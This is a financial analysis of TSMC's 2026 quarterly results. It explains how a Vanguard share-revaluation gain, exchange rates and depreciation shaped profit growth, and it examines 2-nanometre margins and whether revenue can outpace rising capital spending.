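Most of the jump in non-operating income came from TSMC's stake in Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. In May, TSMC sold 152 million Vanguard shares, which reduced its stake from 28% to 19%. Under accounting rules, TSMC no longer had significant influence over Vanguard, so it had to revalue its remaining shares at market price. The total gain was NT$63.2 billion. Roughly 70% of it was unrealized, since TSMC received NT$24.3 billion in cash and still held shares worth NT$56.4 billion.

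The gain added NT$2.24 to earnings per share, according to TSMC, or about NT$58 billion after tax. Without it, net income would have grown by 62.8%. The remaining shares can't produce another such gain, because changes in their value are now excluded from net income.

The comparison with the second quarter of 2025 also made TSMC's results look somewhat better. The US dollar was weaker then, at NT$31.05 compared with about NT$31.6 a year later, which reduced the value of TSMC's sales in Taiwan dollars. Depreciation was also at its highest of the year, about NT$21 billion above the average of the other three quarters. Non-operating items didn't weaken the 2025 quarter, because other gains more than made up for a foreign exchange loss of NT$4.8 billion.

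The next table removes these effects one after another.

| Version of the second quarter | Net income growth | Revenue growth | Gap, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As reported | 77.4% | 36.0% | 41.4 |
| Without the Vanguard gain | 62.8% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Also at the 2025 exchange rate | 58.3% | 33.7% | 24.6 |
| Also with average depreciation in the 2025 quarter | 51.8% | 33.7% | 18.1 |

The last two rows probably remove too much, because they assume that all TSMC's costs are in NT dollars and that lower depreciation would have raised profit in the same quarter. Even so, an 18-point gap remains. The share sale explains about a fifth of the reported profit growth and more than a third of the gap.

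Gross margin, which the share sale didn't affect, was 67.7%, slightly above the top of the forecast range. Huang credited cost savings and slightly fuller factories, and said overseas fabs had offset part of the gain. Inventories grew by NT$74 billion during the quarter, mainly because of 2-nanometre production. Part of the new depreciation was counted in the value of those unsold wafers rather than in the cost of sales, which probably helped the margin too.

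### The third quarter and 2-nanometre

In the third quarter, revenue grew 50.9% to NT$1,494 billion, and net income grew 68.7% to NT$763 billion. In US dollars, revenue grew 41.2%, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). In NT dollars, profit growth exceeded revenue growth by 17.8 percentage points, the smallest gap of the three quarters.

An unusually low tax bill in 2025 made net income growth smaller. TSMC's *2025Q3 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) show tax of 14.0% of income before tax, compared with about 16% a year later. At the same tax rate in both quarters, net income would have grown by about 73%, close to the growth of about 75% in operating income.

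Net margin fell from 55.6% in the second quarter to 51.1% in the third. As *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026) explains, this was mainly because the Vanguard gain was not repeated, and operating income still rose by 14.3% over the same period.

The fall in gross margin, from 67.7% to 66.4%, did come from the chip business. Huang attributed it to the new 2-nanometre node, which had grown from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue. In July he had predicted that the node would take 3 to 4 points off the margin in the second half. That was slightly milder than the April forecast of 2 to 3 points for the full year, which implied 3.5 to 5.3 points for the second half.

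TSMC doesn't publish a gross margin for its 2-nanometre chips, but the July forecast allows an estimate. If the chips lowered the company's gross margin by 3 to 4 points, everything else TSMC sold had a gross margin of 69.4% to 70.4%. The 2-nanometre chips made up about 7% of total revenue, so their gross margin would have been roughly 12% to 25%. That is plausible for a factory with new machines and rising output, and it means the chips were already adding to gross profit while lowering the average margin.

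It also means the margin on TSMC's other business was still improving. The exchange rate accounted for only about 0.4 points of that improvement over the second quarter. Huang had expected help from productivity, capacity sharing and "very strong demand" for the newest nodes. He didn't say whether the demand would help by filling factories or by raising prices.

However, TSMC was beating its gross margin forecasts by less each quarter. Gross margin exceeded the top of the forecast range by 2.0 points in the third quarter of 2025, then by 1.3, 1.2 and 0.2 points in the next three quarters. In the third quarter of 2026, it fell within the forecast range of 65% to 67%. Operating margin, at 58.7%, was still above its forecast range. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports that gross margin was 6.9 points higher than a year earlier and operating margin 8.1 points higher.

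The exchange rate accounts for about 2 of the 6.9 points. A US dollar bought about NT$32.0 in the third quarter, nearly 7% more than a year earlier. At the year-earlier rate, gross margin would have been 64.1% if all costs were in NT dollars, or 64.7% if a quarter of them moved with the US dollar. In the first quarter, the exchange rate had worked against TSMC.

### Did the gap persist?

For the fourth quarter, TSMC forecast revenue of US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion, a gross margin of 65% to 67% and an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5%, assuming NT$31.8 to the US dollar. The table uses the midpoints to compare growth in revenue with growth in operating income, which excludes the Vanguard gain and tax. The last column assumes all costs are in NT dollars.

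| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue growth | Operating income growth | Gap, points | Gap at the previous year's exchange rate, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 35.1% | 61.9% | 26.7 | about 33 |
| Second | 36.0% | 65.4% | 29.4 | about 27 |
| Third | 50.9% | 75% | 24 | about 15 |
| Fourth, forecast | 62% | 73% | 11 | about 7 |

At a constant exchange rate, the gap between operating income growth and revenue growth narrowed in every quarter. New costs were part of the reason, but the main one was that the earlier quarters used for comparison had increasingly high margins. Operating margin had already risen from 48.5% in the first quarter of 2025 to 54.0% in the fourth. If TSMC's operating margin is 58.1% again in the first quarter of 2027, the gap will be zero even though the margin has not fallen.

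### Can sales keep ahead of depreciation?

TSMC's forecasts of its 2026 costs were fairly accurate, but its sales forecasts were much too low. In January it expected revenue to grow by close to 30% in US dollars, in April by more than 30%, in July by slightly more than 40%, and in October by about 44%. If depreciation rises as forecast and fourth-quarter sales reach the midpoint of TSMC's forecast range, depreciation will fall from about 18% of revenue in 2025 to about 14% in 2026.

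Overseas fabs also reduced margins less than they might have. In October, Huang put the reduction at close to 2 percentage points for 2026, the bottom of the earlier range, and credited TSMC's larger scale and cost savings, according to the transcript published by 张. He still expected it to widen to 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more American fabs start up. He did not include chemicals and gases in his prepared list of pressures in either July or October. Any increase in their cost was probably too small to single out, or TSMC absorbed it elsewhere.

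In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget above the April plan, to between US$60 billion and US$64 billion, and it kept that range in October. It had spent US$40.6 billion by the end of September, which leaves US$19 billion to US$23 billion for the fourth quarter. Spending for the year would be 47% to 56% higher than in 2025, a larger increase than the 44% forecast for revenue. Huang said in January that spending over the next three years would be "significantly higher" than over the last three, and in July he said "even more significantly higher".

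TSMC spent an average of US$33 billion a year from 2021 to 2025, and its 2026 budget is almost twice that. Depreciation is rising because the machines added each year cost more than those that become fully depreciated. 张 cites an average analyst forecast of US$75 billion in spending for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at US$85 billion and UBS at US$90 billion. 张 also says TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, instead of its usual four or five. TSMC plans to more than double its capacity for the 2-nanometre family in 2027, which will add many more machines while the first ones are still being depreciated.

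None of this has to lower the margin if sales grow enough. The table starts from figures for the first quarter of 2026 and changes only shipments and factory depreciation. Prices and staff costs stay the same, and other costs rise or fall with shipments.

| Shipments compared with Q1 2026 | Gross margin with Q1 depreciation | Gross margin with 30% more depreciation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% higher | 69.5% | 66.2% |
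| The same | 66.2% | 62.2% |
| 20% lower | 61.3% | 56.3% |

The January forecast implied roughly 30% more depreciation for the rest of the year. With that increase, TSMC needed to ship 20% more wafers to keep its margin at 66.2%. Its revenue had grown by 32% by the third quarter, which left room for the other new costs.

A fall in demand would reduce gross margin much more. If shipments fell by 20% after depreciation had risen, the margin would drop by about ten points, almost to the 56% that TSMC has set as its long-term minimum. The margin of early 2026 therefore depends on the AI boom both to keep existing factories full and to bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of the ones TSMC is now building.
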